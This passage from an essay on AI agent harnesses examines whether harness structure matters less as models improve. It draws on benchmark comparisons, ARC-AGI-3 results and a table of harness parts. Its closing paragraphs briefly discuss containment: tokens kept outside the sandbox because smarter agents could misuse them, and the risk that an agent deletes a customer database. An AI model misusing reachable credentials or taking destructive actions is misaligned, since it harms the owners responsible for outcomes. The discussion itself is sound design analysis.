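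### Whether the differences are shrinking

If models are outgrowing their harnesses, the choice of harness should matter less for stronger models, and some comparisons show this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares OpenCode, a full coding product, with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent on 300 software tasks. OpenCode led by about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.67 points, or eight tasks, with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published results on software repairs. Success rates across harnesses ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, these figures come from different sources, and scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ.

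Other results suggest the opposite. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% on research tasks whatever the harness. Switching to the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but only 6.1 in Claude Code, so the gap between harnesses grew. The larger gain in the simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, still supports the expiry objection.

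*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, better models' scores varied less across harnesses (correlation −0.73). When only full marks counted, model quality and this variation were barely correlated (+0.16). This may be because strong models do most of a task well in any harness but still depend on the harness for the last details.

More features don't reliably improve a harness. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), researchers ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 software repairs. Brilliantov and colleagues summarise the result as showing no statistically significant improvement. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses across seven models and finds that none is consistently ahead. Even with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, had at most a small lead.

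Yet the gaps between harnesses can be large. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace in which changing the harness changed one model's GAIA score by up to 28 points. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and harness, and finds that the best harness for a model depended on the task. It links much of the variation to how a harness reports failures, continues interrupted work and decides that a task is finished. The study ran each task once and didn't give every combination the same tools, so it doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

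### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long histories.

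| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with OpenAI's context management cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with no reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other.

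OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of deleting messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

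In both of ARC Prize's harnesses, the model chooses its own moves, with no set stages or order of steps. The harnesses differ in what the model can see of its earlier work, so the gap between them is strong evidence that managing context well helps, but it doesn't support fixed control flow. The gap is also consistent with Pai and Xian's hash experiment, in which the agent usually failed early when its private reasoning disappeared.

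The table also shows that, in the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, so it loses less when the harness discards private reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

The result only partly answers the objection that structure stops being useful as models improve. The standard harness has structure of its own, and some of the gap may come from the harm it does by discarding text. ARC Prize's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work with both, so Astra was at a disadvantage without them. But the result does show that one of the strongest models available still depends heavily on what the software around it preserves.

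Other companies' models show similar jumps. Strands Agents says that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on the same benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%.

### Temporary, moving or permanent

The engineers who see structure as temporary support have good evidence for that view in the cases of prescribed search, fixed sprints and teams of agents, but the view is weaker as a general rule. Malena's developers, for example, removed the components that prescribed how the model should work but kept the limits on what it could run.

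Rajasekaran argues that as models improve, useful harness designs shift to harder tasks without becoming fewer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly argues that stronger models take over the work of the simpler parts of a harness and make more ambitious ones possible. Anthropic's engineers, for example, first gave each agent in their hosted service a single container because earlier models couldn't handle several environments at once. Once models could, the single container became the limitation, so the engineers built a system that could connect one agent to many environments.

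*Harness-Zero* (2026) tests a design in which a second agent reviews and edits the first one's steps in place of a coded harness. On one benchmark, this design scored 4 points higher than the coded harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 12 points lower with the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The small model replaced two thirds of the steps it reviewed, mostly with worse ones. A form of control that is harmful with a weak model can become useful with a stronger one. Astra built some of its own structure when ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game with guards. It wrote a program for navigation, added others for combat and patrols, and checked their predictions against the game.

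It is hard to imagine evidence against the view that structure moves to harder tasks as models improve, because there will always be some task that the newest model can't do alone. But most companies have a fixed set of tasks, so their harnesses may well get simpler.

The third view is that some structure is permanent because it was never meant to make up for models' lack of skill. Anthropic designed its hosted service so that developers can replace the harness without changing the interfaces of the event log and the sandbox. It compares these interfaces to the command for reading a file, which works the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern drive.

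Some structure may also last for a mathematical reason. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure internally. Repeated calls with stored state can then achieve what the model alone can't. This is an argument for the agent loop and its memory, but it doesn't show that a programmer has to choose the steps.

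### Sorting the parts by their assumptions

Whether a part of the harness will last depends on what it assumes.

| Part of the harness | What it assumes | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Resets against early stopping, fixed sprints, prescribed steps | The model lacks a particular skill | The part becomes useless or gets in the way |
| Planner, evaluator | The task is at the edge of the model's ability | The part remains useful for harder tasks or costlier mistakes |
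| Compaction, elision, subagents | The window is finite and reading costs money | Little, unless windows grow or prices fall too |
| Checkpoints, event logs, idempotency keys | Computers crash and messages get lost | Almost none |
| Permissions, approvals, audit records | Somebody else is responsible for the outcome | The owner may choose to allow more |

The third row is the least certain. A better model may write better summaries or make better choices about what to read, and a more efficient way of processing long contexts could make some of this work unnecessary. Breunig expects that giving models clear and consistent instructions will remain difficult however good the models get, since people still struggle to do this with each other.

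The fourth row is the most secure. Li's proof about delayed orders, for example, holds however clever the agent is.

The same part can appear in more than one row. A handoff file added because of context anxiety is no longer needed for that purpose once the model stops showing it, but the company may still want the file after a crash. A script that runs the migration's tests catches the model's mistakes and also gives the company evidence to show a customer. An engineer therefore needs to know all the reasons for having a part before removing it.

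Some protections also depend on the model lacking a skill, so they become less safe, rather than unnecessary, as models improve. For example, leaving an access token with narrow permissions within an agent's reach assumes that the agent can't do much harm with it. Anthropic says this assumption becomes less certain as models get smarter, which is one reason it keeps tokens outside the sandbox.

Removal experiments are a poor way to test such protections, because a rare accident may not happen in any of the runs. Rajasekaran needed only one run to see that the model no longer needed sprints, but one run provides almost no evidence about whether an agent will ever delete the customer database.
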